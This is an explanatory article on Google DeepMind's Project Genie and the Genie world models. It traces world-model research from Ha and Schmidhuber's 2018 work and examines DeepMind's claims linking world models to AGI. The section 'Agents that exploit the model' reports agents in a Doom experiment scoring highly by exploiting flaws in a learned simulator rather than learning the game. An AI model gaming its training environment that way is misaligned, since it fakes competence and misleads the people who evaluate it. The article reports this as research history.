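# Project Genie and Google DeepMind's claim that world models lead toward general AI

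## What a world model is, and what DeepMind means by AGI

On 29 January 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, released Project Genie, a web tool that lets people create small playable worlds and move around in them. The company presented it as work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do the full range of cognitive tasks that people can.

A world model is an AI system that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. The idea is older than Google DeepMind, which uses it to connect Project Genie to general AI. The company describes Genie 3, the system that powered Project Genie at launch, as "a general purpose world model".

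### Predicting the next observation

Divide time into steps. At step t the system receives an observation, oₜ, which for Genie is an image. Somebody then takes an action, aₜ. That somebody may be a person at a keyboard or an agent, meaning an AI system that observes an environment and chooses actions to reach a goal. The world model assigns a probability to each observation that might come next, given everything so far:

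P(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second of a ball at rest on a floor, 50 cm from the left-hand wall. The action is a push to the right that sets the ball moving at 100 cm a second, and friction removes a tenth of its speed with every frame. Given the still frames and the push, a good world model produces frames with the ball at 60 cm, 69 cm and then about 77 cm. Without the push, it produces frames with the ball still at 50 cm. The model has to learn this behavior from the pixels and actions it receives in training, without being given the distances, the friction or Newton's laws.

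The formula includes the past because a single picture can't show whether a ball is rolling or resting; it takes two frames to show speed. It gives probabilities because the ball may hit a table leg and could bounce to either side. A model that predicted only one outcome would tend to average the two and show the ball passing through the leg.

To predict further ahead, the model takes its own predicted frame as the next observation and predicts again. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the resulting sequence a simulated rollout. Mistakes add up. If every predicted frame moves the ball one centimetre too far, the ball is half a metre out after five seconds. The survey defines model error as the gap between the model and the true environment, judged by its effect on planning rather than by statistical fit. By that standard, a ball that rolls through a wall is a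 serious error and smudged floorboards hardly count as one, even if the smudges cover more pixels.

Shlomi Fruchter, who co-leads Genie's development with Jack Parker-Holder, compares world models with language models in Google's *Ask a Techspert*. He says a language model is trained to predict the next word and in doing so acquires a representation of language. Similarly, a world model is trained to predict what happens next as an agent acts, and "through this simple task" acquires a representation of the world. The claim that this training produces a representation of the world is a hypothesis, and much of DeepMind's case depends on it.

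### An agent trained inside its own predictions

Parker-Holder credits *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) with popularizing the term, and says it was the first time anyone had trained a world model from visual input. The second claim is too generous, because *World Models* cites a 1991 network that predicted the next frame of a video, and presents its work as a distillation of ideas that Jürgen Schmidhuber had been publishing since 1990. The economics survey more carefully describes it as the first paper to make training an agent inside a model's compressed predictions work at scale, starting from pixels.

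Ha and Schmidhuber built their agent from a compressor, a memory network and a controller. The compressor, a variational autoencoder, turns each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers, z, and learns to do so by trying to rebuild the frame from the list. The memory network is a recurrent network, one that carries a running internal state, h, from each step to the next. It outputs a probability distribution over the next compressed frame:

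P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ)

This is the general formula again, with compressed frames in place of images and h in place of the whole past. The controller chooses the action by multiplying z and h by a table of weights and adding a constant. In the first experiment, the compressor had about 4.3 million adjustable parameters, the memory network about 420,000 and the controller 867. Ha and Schmidhuber wanted to put nearly all the complexity in the world model, so that the search for good behaviour would have only a few hundred numbers to adjust. They ran that search with an evolutionary method, which tries many variants of the controller and creates new ones from those that score best.

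Ha and Schmidhuber first tested their system on a car-racing game with randomly generated tracks. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random driving, trained the compressor and then the memory network on the recordings, and then evolved a controller to collect points. The game counts as solved at an average score of 900 over 100 consecutive trials. Given only the compressed current frame, the controller averaged 632 and wobbled off the track at sharp corners. When it also received the memory network's internal state, it averaged 906, against 838 for the best earlier entry on the public leaderboard. The gain came from information about what was likely to happen next. However, the controller did not plan by simulating possible futures, and it trained in the real game throughout.

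The second test went further, and it is the one people usually mean when they cite the paper. In a scenario from the shooting game Doom, monsters across a room throw fireballs that the agent has to dodge. An episode lasts at most 2,100 time steps, about a minute, and the task counts as solved if the agent survives an average of 750. Ha and Schmidhuber again recorded 10,000 random episodes, but this time they also trained the memory network to predict whether the agent would die in the next frame. The network could then replace the game, because it could take an action and return a predicted next state and whether the agent had died. The controller evolved entirely inside this predicted world, where it survived for about 900 steps. In real Doom, with no further training, it averaged about 1,100.

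The model that produced this result was not very accurate and could not keep the number of monsters right, but it was good enough for dodging. This supports the survey's point that the importance of an error depends on its effect on the task.

### Agents that exploit the model

Earlier attempts at the Doom experiment went wrong because the agent found ways of moving that, in some episodes, stopped the monsters in the predicted world from shooting at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in Doom itself. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts these attempts under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game" and notes that the high score could easily have been mistaken for skill at Doom.

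Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why an agent can exploit a learned model's mistakes. First, the model is reliable only near the situations in its training data, and an agent seeking reward will leave that region and stay where the model's mistakes increase its reward. Second, their controller had access to the memory network's internal state, which is rather like letting a player read and manipulate the game engine's memory.

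To make the model's flaws harder to exploit, they adjusted how randomly they sampled its predictions. The memory network outputs a probability distribution over possible next states, and a setting called temperature controls how often they draw the less likely ones. At a low temperature, they nearly always draw the most probable state. At a higher one, unlikely events happen more often, fireballs take odder paths, and a trick that depends on one precise flaw stops working reliably. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one in the real game.

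| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in real Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

The two agents with nearly perfect scores inside the model did no better in Doom than an agent pressing keys at random. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so the agent had nothing to learn. Too high a temperature also hurts, because the added noise makes the predicted world too hard to learn in. The best temperature was in between, but even there scores varied by ± 556, so many games ended early.

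Only the column for the real game shows that 1.15 is the right temperature. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the agent without the real game, but they still needed it to collect the recordings and to find out which agent played well.

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the paper, acknowledges other limits. Its tasks were simple enough for random play to reach everything worth recording. In a harder environment, an agent sees some places only after it has learned how to get to them, so it would have to repeatedly explore, record what it finds and retrain the model. The paper also expresses doubt that a network of that size could store everything the agent would record. Later systems have far more capacity, but that alone does not stop an agent from finding the places where a model is wrong.

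### What DeepMind means by AGI

DeepMind has published more than one definition of AGI, and the differences affect how much a world model could contribute.

The most formal definition comes from Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), who proposed a scale called Levels of AGI in *Position*. The scale grades a system on performance (how well it does a task) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do). "Competent AGI", the level they think best matches most earlier uses of the term, requires a system to reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. "Skilled" adults are those who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing compares the system with people who can write English. The higher levels are Expert, at the 90th percentile, Virtuoso, at the 99th, and Superhuman, which outperforms everyone.

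Morris and colleagues base their scale on what a system can do, regardless of how it does it, so no particular mechanism is necessary for AGI. They also don't require physical tasks, though they allow that a system may need a body to acquire some kinds of knowledge about the world. In that case, having a body would be critical to some routes to AGI but still not part of the definition.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and its chief executive when Project Genie appeared, uses a much more demanding definition of AGI. In a Davos interview in the month of the launch, which Kantrowitz published in full in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, Hassabis reserved the term for a machine with every cognitive ability that people have, "and I mean all". Those abilities include inventing a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art. He also included physical intelligence, with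 elite athletes as the standard, and estimated that AGI was five to ten years away.

Kantrowitz objected that most people would call such a system superintelligent. Hassabis answered that individual humans have done these things, so the human brain is capable of them. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) argues more fully that the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible, so nobody can be sure of having built it until a machine matches everything the brain is known to do. This position is coherent, but it sets a standard no actual person meets, because it combines the abilities of people as different as Einstein, Mozart and a professional tennis player.

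Hassabis has proposed testing for AGI by training a system only on what people knew up to 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. (程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, reporting on an October interview, gives a different version, with a cutoff of 1901 and Einstein's 1905 papers as the target.) Nearly all skilled physicists would fail this test. A system could therefore be a Competent AGI, and quite possibly a Virtuoso one, without coming near what Hassabis means by AGI.

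DeepMind researchers still use the lower bar. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and reserves "superintelligence" for one that outperforms large organisations of experts. Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, who came up with the term AGI independently in 2001, co-wrote both that report and the Levels paper. So when Hassabis shortened his forecast to two or three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in October in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, he was forecasting a different target from the one in the company's research papers.

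*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), to which Legg also contributed, is the most detailed of these documents. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes to score AI systems on each against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Several of the abilities it lists are close to what a world model does, including planning and intuitive physics. Intuitive physics includes gravity, momentum and object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists while it is out of view. But Burnell and colleagues, like Morris and colleagues, decline to specify how a system should acquire these abilities.

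None of the definitions mentions world models. The claim that AGI needs one is a hypothesis about how to achieve it, and Hassabis presents it that way, saying a world model would be, "I think, essential for AGI". The hypothesis is easier to defend under his definition, where a machine has to handle a body in the physical world, than under the Levels scale, where a system could in principle qualify without physical skills.

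### Three ways a world model could matter

People at DeepMind have given three different reasons for thinking that world models lead toward AGI, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

*As a part of the agent.* An agent that contains a world model can predict the results of actions before it takes any. Suppose its goal is for the ball from the earlier example to stop 120 cm from the wall. It runs the model with pushes of 50, 70 and 100 cm a second, finds that the ball stops at about 100, 120 and 150 cm, and chooses the second push. Hassabis stressed this use at Davos, where his example was a robot imagining many possible trajectories from its current situation. He also wants agents to use world models for very long plans, such as studying four years for a degree to get a better job in ten. The argument is weaker for such plans, at least if the model works frame by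 frame. Ten years at ten frames a second is about three billion frames, and people don't choose a degree by picturing every moment. Long-term planning needs a model that can skip detail. Hassabis says he plans to eventually merge video, image and language abilities into one system. That system might be able to skip detail, but the ability to generate a convincing room is little evidence that it will.

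A world model used *as a source of experience* stays outside the agent, which practices in it. In the interview with Google, Parker-Holder says that letting agents learn in the actual world would be dangerous and costly, and that a simulation would provide a testing ground. The Doom experiment is the small-scale precedent. A high score in the generated world establishes very little, so the agent also has to perform elsewhere, and Ha and Schmidhuber could test theirs in the original game. A world that Genie generates from a sentence has no original, so a test of transfer has to use some other environment. The result means more when that environment differs more from the generated one.

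*As a sign of understanding.* Hassabis told Kantrowitz that "one way to exhibit understanding is to be able to generate it", speaking of DeepMind's video model, Veo, and its grasp of how liquids and objects behave. In the conversation with Manyika, the examples are flowing liquids, reflections in glass and shadows, all learned from videos. On this view, a good world model is itself a piece of general intelligence, even if no agent ever uses it. The difficulty is that Hassabis judges the result by whether it satisfies the human eye, and he concedes that the physics is not completely accurate. The eye is a fair judge of ordinary scenes, but those are also the scenes that fill the training videos. The flaws in the Doom model appeared only when an agent behaved in ways that the recordings did not cover. A stricter test would put the model in unusual situations and compare its predictions with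 what happens, much as Burnell and colleagues ask for tasks that a system cannot have met in training.

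## 2024 to 2025: the Genie models and the first statements of the claim

Ha and Schmidhuber could train their Doom model because they had recorded the agent's action at every frame. People upload vast amounts of gameplay video to the internet, but hardly anyone uploads the button presses, and without them a model can't learn what each button does. In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) got around this by training a model to infer the actions from the video frames.

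The system, now known as Genie 1, turns a single image, such as a photograph or a hand-drawn sketch, into a two-dimensional platform game, in which a figure runs and jumps between ledges. Each time the user picks an action, the model produces the next frame.

### Genie 1: a playable world from unlabelled video

To collect training data, Bruce and colleagues searched public videos for titles that mentioned platform games. They cut the results into 16-second clips at ten frames a second and 160 by 90 pixels. This gave them 55 million clips, about 244,000 hours, but menu screens and streamers' faces spoiled many of them. The team spent about ten hours grading 10,000 videos by hand, then trained a small classifier on the best and worst to decide which clips to keep. This left 6.8 million clips, about 30,000 hours. A test model trained on this smaller set produced better video than one trained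 on all the clips.

Genie 1 has three parts, with about 10.7 billion adjustable parameters in total.

The *video tokenizer*, which has 200 million parameters, does the same job as the compressor in the Doom experiment and learns it in the same way. It divides each frame into patches four pixels across and replaces each patch with one of 1,024 codes, called tokens. Judging by the number of tokens used in training, each frame becomes about 920 tokens. The tokenizer also takes earlier frames into account, so a token can carry information about movement. When Bruce and colleagues tried a tokenizer that handled each frame separately, the generated video was clearly worse.

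The *latent action model*, with 300 million parameters, infers the actions. It has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder receives the frames so far, x₁ to xₜ, together with the next frame, xₜ₊₁, and chooses one of eight codes, ãₜ, to stand for whatever happened in between. The decoder receives the earlier frames and the codes, but not the next frame, and has to predict it:

x̂ₜ₊₁ = D(x₁, …, xₜ, ã₁, …, ãₜ)

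Suppose a clip shows a figure standing at the edge of a gap. In the next frame the figure may be further left, further right or off the ground. The decoder can predict the colour of the sky and the shape of the ledge from the earlier frames, but not what the player did. A choice among eight codes carries only three bits, far too little to describe a picture. The encoder therefore does best by using the code for the change that the earlier frames don't determine, which in a platform game is usually the player's move.

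This method does not guarantee that a code will stand for a button. A code could equally stand for an enemy's movement, if that helped the decoder more. In practice, Bruce and colleagues found that the same code had the same effect in very different pictures, and that the codes included left, right, jump and do nothing. The user still has to learn by trial what each code does, as with an unfamiliar game controller. Allowing more codes improved the model but made it harder to play. After training, the team discarded the encoder and decoder and kept only the list of eight codes for the user to choose from.

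The *dynamics model* is by far the largest part, with 10.1 billion parameters. It predicts the tokens of the next frame from the earlier tokens and the actions:

P(zₜ₊₁ | z₁, …, zₜ, ã₁, …, ãₜ)

This is the general formula for a world model, with tokens in place of images and inferred actions in place of recorded ones. During training, the team hid at least half of the tokens at random and had the model fill them in. When someone plays, all the tokens of the next frame start hidden, and the model fills them in over 25 rounds. The tokenizer's decoder then turns them into a picture.

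All three parts are transformers, the type of network behind language models. A standard transformer compares every token with every other, which requires a lot of computation for video. For 16 frames of 920 tokens each, it would make about 217 million comparisons among 14,720 tokens. Genie 1 reduces this to about 14 million by alternating between two steps. It first compares each token with the others in the same frame, then with the tokens at the same position in other frames. Most of the comparisons are within frames, and their number grows in proportion to the number of frames rather than its square.

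Bruce and colleagues also needed a way to measure whether the actions had any effect. They took a real clip and had Genie continue it twice from the same start, once with the actions inferred from the clip and once with random ones. They then compared both continuations with the real frame at the fourth step, using a standard measure of similarity between images, PSNR:

ΔPSNR = PSNR(real, with inferred actions) − PSNR(real, with random actions)

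If the actions had no effect, the difference would be about zero. It was 1.91 on platform games in a 2.5-billion-parameter version of the model. On videos of robot arms, it was 2.07 in a smaller model, even though the team had ignored the robots' recorded actions. A larger robot model learned consistent codes for moving the arm up, down and left, and reproduced the way a bag of chips deforms in the gripper. The robot results matter more for DeepMind's later argument because they show that the method isn't confined to games.

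The paper includes one experiment with an agent, in a platform game called CoinRun. The latent action model watched videos of an expert player and labelled each step with one of its eight codes. The agent learned to predict these codes, and 200 examples with real button presses were enough to translate them into buttons. It then solved as many levels as an agent that had learned from the expert's real actions throughout. This is good evidence that the inferred actions are meaningful. However, the agent learned from recordings of CoinRun, not inside a world generated by Genie, so the experiment doesn't test whether generated worlds can train agents.

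Genie 1 was severely limited as a place for AI agents to practice. Its memory held only 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of play, and it generated about one frame a second, a tenth of the speed of its training videos. Bruce and colleagues also warned that it could "hallucinate unrealistic futures".

Google DeepMind withheld the trained Genie model and its dataset, but published the design in enough detail for others to rebuild it. *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* (2024) describes one reconstruction, GenieRedux, which has the same three components. The paper also describes a variant that uses an agent's real actions, to remove the uncertainty of inferring them.

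### What changed in Genie 2 and Genie 3

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024), published on 4 December, presented a model that generates three-dimensional worlds. This model too starts from an image, and the user steers with a keyboard and mouse. In most of the examples, Google's image generator had made the starting image from a text description. The examples include doors that open, balloons that burst and characters that move on their own. They also include failures, such as a ghost that appears in a garden while the player does nothing and a character who does parkour instead of snowboarding.

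Genie 2 produces frames by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it in steps until a compressed frame is left. It still works frame by frame, using past frames and the latest action. To make the controls more reliable, the team used classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference that an action makes to the prediction. The full model was too slow to play live. A distilled version, trained to imitate the full model with less computation, ran in real time but with worse picture quality. All the published examples came from the full model.

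Parker-Holder and colleagues reported that Genie 2 could generate consistent worlds "for up to a minute", although most of their examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. They also said that it could remember parts of the world that had gone out of view. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025) puts the limit of that memory at around ten seconds. The two figures are compatible, because a world can look coherent for a minute while the model keeps replacing whatever the player left behind. In *Genie 2*, the programmer Simon Willison gives a more extreme example from Oasis, a rival model that imitates Minecraft. When a player looked straight up at the sky and then down again, Oasis had replaced the old world with a new one.

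On 5 August 2025, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced Genie 3, a model that generates a world from a text prompt and runs in real time at 24 frames a second in 720p. A session could last a few minutes, and the model's visual memory reached back about one minute. Users could also type in changes during play, such as rain or a new character. DeepMind calls these changes promptable world events.

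| | Genie 1 | Genie 2 | Genie 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | February 2024 | December 2024 | August 2025 |
| Worlds | 2D platform games | 3D | 3D |
| Starting point | Image | Image | Text |
| Resolution | 160 × 90 | 360p | 720p |
| Speed | About 1 frame a second | Real time only at reduced quality | 24 frames a second |
| Duration | No figure published | Up to a minute, mostly 10–20 seconds | A few minutes |
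| Memory | 16 frames (1.6 seconds of play) | About 10 seconds | About a minute |
| Parameters | 10.7 billion | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Training data | 30,000 hours of gameplay video | "A large video dataset" | Not disclosed |

The resolution for Genie 2 comes from PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025), which reproduces Google's comparison of its models. Genie 3's 720p frames have 64 times as many pixels as Genie 1's, and it produces 24 times as many frames per second. The number of pixels generated per second therefore grew by a factor of about 1,500 in 18 months. Nobody outside Google knows how much of that increase came from better methods and how much from more hardware.

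Google disclosed less with each model. Its short technical outline of Genie 2 left out the model's size, the contents of the dataset, and whether the training videos came with recorded key presses or the model had to infer them, as Genie 1 did. The Genie 3 announcement has even less technical detail. It describes a model that works frame by frame and refers back to what it has already generated, but omits the size, the training data, the hardware and the design of the memory. Researchers could rebuild Genie 1 from its paper, but Google published no comparably detailed account of Genie 2 or Genie 3.

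This makes one of the central claims about Genie 3 hard to assess. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call its consistency "an emergent capability". They contrast it with methods such as Gaussian splatting, which store a three-dimensional model of the scene, so a tree stays in place because its position is stored. Genie 3 has no stored model of the scene, and a tree stays in place only if Genie 3 draws it there again. Consistency without a stored model is impressive, but "emergent" could mean only that nobody programmed a map, or it could mean that nobody trained Genie 3 specifically for consistency. Outsiders can't tell which is true without knowing the training method.

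### Why long consistency is hard

Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that generating a world frame by frame is usually harder than generating a whole video, because inaccuracies accumulate. A model that produces a whole clip at once can adjust the beginning to fit the end, but an interactive model can't, because the user has already seen the beginning and hasn't yet decided what to do next.

Staying consistent for 60 seconds of play is demanding because, at 24 frames a second, it takes 1,440 frames. If each frame independently has a 99.9% chance of being consistent with everything before it, the chance that all 1,440 are consistent is 0.999¹⁴⁴⁰, or about 24%.

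| Probability that a frame is consistent | 60 seconds (1,440 frames) | 3 minutes (4,320 frames) | 1 hour (86,400 frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 24% | 1.3% | Practically 0% |
| 0.9999 | 87% | 65% | 0.02% |
| 0.99999 | 99% | 96% | 42% |

These probabilities are illustrative, not measurements of any Genie model. A model with one bad frame in a thousand makes a mistake about every 42 seconds, and an improvement that looks negligible in a single frame greatly changes the chance of a minute of play without mistakes. The last column matters most for DeepMind's plans because agents would need hours of continuous interaction for proper training, according to a TechCrunch report on the Genie 3 launch reproduced in bdtechtube's *DeepMind thinks its new Genie 3 world model presents a stepping stone* (2025). A model that gets through a minute without a mistake 87% of the time would get through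 an hour about once in 5,700 attempts.

In practice, generated frames aren't independent, mainly because p falls after the first mistake. *BAgger* (2025), which proposes a remedy, traces the problem to a mismatch between training and use. The model trains by predicting the next frame from real frames, but in use it has to predict from frames it generated itself. If one of those is slightly blurred, it is unlike the frames the model trained on, so the next frame is likely to be worse.

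The amount of movement also affects image stability. *StableWorld* (2026) reports tests on an openly available video model called Self-Forcing. The picture rarely collapsed when the scene changed often, but when the model stayed in one scene with little change, small errors built up from frame to frame until the image broke down. A plausible explanation is that a new scene replaces the damaged material, while a static one keeps reusing it. If Genie models behave similarly, a robot practicing for a long time at one workbench would be harder to simulate than a flight along a canyon.

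Errors can also shrink. Xu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldRoamBench*, often saw models collapse in the middle of a run and then partly recover. A comparison of the first and last seconds would miss this, so they average the picture quality over every three-second stretch and calculate the drop from the best stretch to the worst:

D = (best − worst) / best

A value of 0.05 means that the worst three seconds scored 5% below the best.

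Forgetting is a separate problem from drift, the gradual decay of the picture. *Entropy-Guided k-Guard Sampling for Long-Horizon Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026) lists memory bottlenecks alongside accumulating errors as a core difficulty. Even if every frame were flawless, a model with ten seconds of memory would have to generate the house behind the player from scratch if the player turned back to it after eleven. The model could consult everything it has generated, but the computation required grows quickly. At Genie 1's rate of 920 tokens a frame, one minute at 24 frames a second comes to about 1.3 million tokens, and the model has to find what it needs among them and produce a new frame every 42 milliseconds. *ABot-World-0* (2026) calls full attention to the whole history infeasible and gives this as the reason that long-range drift persists even in models trained on their own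 output. Google's one-minute memory in real time is therefore a considerable achievement, although the company hasn't published how it works.

Xu and colleagues tested more than ten interactive world models, open and closed, for 10 to 60 seconds at a time. To measure memory, they sent the model out along a path and back, reconstructed the scene in three dimensions from each half of the video, and compared the two. A model lost points both for things that had disappeared and for things that hadn't been there before. From short runs to long ones, memory deteriorated more sharply than anything else they measured, and no model was reliable in all respects. (Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which has a world model of its own.)

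A writer for Stanford's Starling Lab (2026) informally tested Genie 3 by recreating a scene from the American Dust Bowl of the 1930s. The writer found the scene spatially coherent for about thirty seconds, after which textures softened and shapes became less definite. This is one person's impression of one scene, but the drift it describes began well within the few minutes that Google gives as the model's range.

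### How the claim took shape

The argument connecting Genie to general AI predates the phrase that made it famous. In February 2024, Bruce and colleagues wrote that a lack of rich and varied environments was one of the main limits on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error. A model like Genie could supply such environments. Their abstract and conclusion mention "generalist agents" but not AGI.

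By December 2024 the same argument extended to AGI. Parker-Holder and colleagues called Genie 2 "the path to solving a structural problem", namely how to train embodied agents (those that act through a body, such as a robot or a game character) safely while giving them the breadth needed for progress towards AGI. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the team said that since the start of the project they had imagined a world model that would one day provide "an endless curriculum for training embodied AGI".

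The next month Tim Brooks, who was hiring for a new DeepMind team to build models that simulate the physical world, shared job listings with a different argument. According to The Washington Times (2025), the listings described large-scale training on video as "on the critical path to artificial general intelligence". In this argument, the training itself is supposed to bring AGI closer, and practice environments for other agents are only one possible use. "Critical path" is also a stronger phrase than any in the Genie posts, because in project planning it means the steps that determine when the whole project can finish.

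On 20 May 2025, at Google's annual developer conference, Hassabis applied the term "world model" to Gemini, the company's main AI model, which works with text, images and sound. SiliconANGLE's *With a flurry of new model features, Google outlines plan* (2025) reported the announcement that day. Google's *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant* describes a plan to extend Gemini 2.5 Pro so that it can "make plans and imagine new experiences" by simulating aspects of the world, as the brain does. Google presents the plan as part of the search for the breakthroughs that AGI requires, and cites Genie 2 as an earlier step in the same direction.

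However, the plan for Gemini makes the world model part of the agent, while Genie generates a world for someone else to act in. Success with Genie is encouraging for the Gemini plan only if what Genie has learned can transfer to a system that reasons and plans, and the statement doesn't explain how Google would do that.

In a comment about Veo 3, reported in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabi says world models are making progress*, Hassabis wrote that building world models "has always been the plan" for reaching AGI. He traced the plan back to his work at 17 on simulation games such as Theme Park. That work shows a long interest in simulated worlds, but programmers wrote the rules of those games by hand, whereas the case for Genie depends on a model learning the rules for itself.

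The phrase "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" comes from the Genie 3 announcement of 5 August 2025. Parker-Holder and Fruchter apply it to world models because, they write, these make it possible to train agents in "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments". They expect the technology to play a critical role as DeepMind pushes toward AGI. They also mention trials in which SIMA, DeepMind's agent for 3D virtual worlds, pursued goals inside Genie 3.

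At the press briefing, Parker-Holder stated the claim more narrowly. According to TechCrunch, he said that world models are key on the path to AGI, "specifically for embodied agents", because real-world situations are particularly hard to simulate. This version is easier to defend, since an agent that writes software can practice cheaply and safely on real software and doesn't need a generated world. But it also covers less, because Morris and colleagues' definition of AGI doesn't require physical tasks.

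Press coverage tended to widen the claim. The announcement described world models in general as a stepping stone, but TechCrunch's headline applied the phrase to Genie 3 itself. IBTimes UK's *Genie 3 Is Here* quoted the announcement's sentence accurately, but introduced it by saying that DeepMind believes world models are "essential" for AGI. That is a stronger claim, because it rules out reaching AGI without world models, while "stepping stone" does not. Hassabis did use the word "essential" at Davos five months later, but the Genie 3 team had not.

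The team repeated its claim later in 2025 in a keynote at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In the abstract, reproduced in NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, the statement about AGI begins with "We believe". The unlimited curriculum now appears in a separate sentence, as a reason to expect progress in research on embodied AI and general-purpose agents.

That reason depends heavily on the word "unlimited". Anyone can write any number of prompts, so there is no obvious limit to the number of worlds, but each one lasted only a few minutes. Parker-Holder and Fruchter acknowledged that agents had a restricted range of actions, mostly moving around. An agent could practice finding its way through a kitchen, but could hardly learn to cook there. Changes such as a sudden storm had to come from a text prompt, and Genie 3 also had trouble simulating several independent agents in one world.

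Besides environments, a curriculum needs tasks, ordered so that each is within reach of an agent that has mastered the earlier ones, and a way to judge whether the agent has succeeded. The Doom model predicted whether the agent would die, which gave the learning process a score. Genie 3, as its developers point out, generates what happens next without information about the agent's goal, so another system has to supply the tasks and scores.

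It is also unclear whether agents can learn useful lessons from an inaccurate simulation. TechCrunch noticed that the snow in a skiing demonstration didn't move as it should around the skier, and TechTalks mentions people who appear to walk backward. According to TechTalks, the lead researchers accept that Genie 3 is not reliable enough to guarantee that an agent that does well in it will do well in reality. They see more immediate value in failures, which can show that an agent is unreliable. But an agent can also fail because of an error in the simulation, such as a floor that gives way.

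## January 2026: the Project Genie launch and what was said about it

For nearly six months after its announcement, only testers whom Google had selected could use Genie 3. Project Genie opened the model to paying customers, and reviewers, game developers and investors soon formed opinions of it. Researchers had announced the earlier Genie models, but two product managers and a director at Google's Creative Lab wrote the launch post, *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026).

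### What Google released

From 29 January, people in the United States aged 18 or over with a personal Google AI Ultra subscription could use Project Genie. The subscription cost $250 a month, according to PC Gamer's *Google's new AI 'world model' has seemingly spooked videogame investors*. Business subscribers had no access.

Project Genie combines three models. Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, makes a picture of the opening scene, and Genie 3 then generates the world as the user moves through it. Rivas and colleagues name Gemini as the third model but don't explain what it does.

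The launch post describes three functions. In *world sketching*, the user describes a character and its surroundings in text, with or without an image, and chooses how the character will move, such as by walking, riding, flying or driving. Nano Banana Pro shows a preview, which the user can edit before entering the world, and the user chooses a first-person or third-person view. In *world exploration*, Genie 3 generates the path ahead in real time. In *world remixing*, the user builds on the prompts behind an existing world. A gallery and a random button offer starting points, and users can download videos of their explorations.

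Remixing a world differs from editing a level in a video game because Genie 3 has no stored model of the scene. A second user can build only on the prompts, and a user who wants to return to a world also has only the prompts to work from. Regenerating a world from the same prompts can produce different results, according to Google's help page *Get started with Project Genie*, which the company has updated since the launch. This hardly matters to somebody playing for fun, but it would matter to a researcher testing an agent. If the agent fails to get through a doorway, it has to try the same doorway again before anyone can tell whether it has improved. Subscribers have no way to repeat a world exactly, though DeepMind's own staff may.

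The public version could do less than the model DeepMind had announced in August. HotHardware's *Google DeepMind Launches Project Genie For AI-Generated Worlds, Try It Here* gives the same resolution and speed as the announcement, but sessions were shorter and users could no longer change the world while they were in it.

| | Genie 3, as announced in August 2025 | Project Genie at launch |
|---|---|---|
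| Who could use it | Selected testers | US subscribers aged 18 or over |
| Starting point | Text | Text, with generated or uploaded images |
| Longest session | A few minutes | 60 seconds |
| Resolution and speed | 720p, 24 frames a second | 720p, 24 frames a second |
| Changes typed in during play | Yes | No |

The 60-second limit on sessions makes the model's memory hard to judge from outside. DeepMind had said that Genie 3's visual memory reached back about a minute, so a session ends about when the opening scene would start to drop out of memory. A subscriber can walk away from a house and find it still there 50 seconds later, but can't check whether it would be there in the third minute. Shlomi Fruchter of the Genie team told TechCrunch at the launch that Google capped sessions at 60 seconds to serve more users, because each session ties up a dedicated chip.

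Rivas and colleagues list the limit as one of three known weaknesses. The other two are that worlds may not look true to life or follow the prompt, the image or real-world physics, and that characters can be hard to control or slow to respond. Earlier in the same post, they write that Genie 3's "breakthrough consistency" makes it possible to simulate "any real-world scenario", with robotics as their first example. That claim is hard to reconcile with the warning about physics. If a generated cup slides off a table in a way no real cup would, the scene may still look fine in a video, but it isn't the kind of simulation a robotics engineer needs.

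Google's help page describes more specific problems. Characters sometimes run backwards, and in some worlds they stop responding to the controls. Some worlds get darker as the session goes on. Google doesn't explain the darkening, but one would expect it from a model that builds each frame on its own earlier frames. If each frame were 0.05% darker than the last, too little for anyone to notice, the picture would lose about half its brightness in 60 seconds at 24 frames a second.

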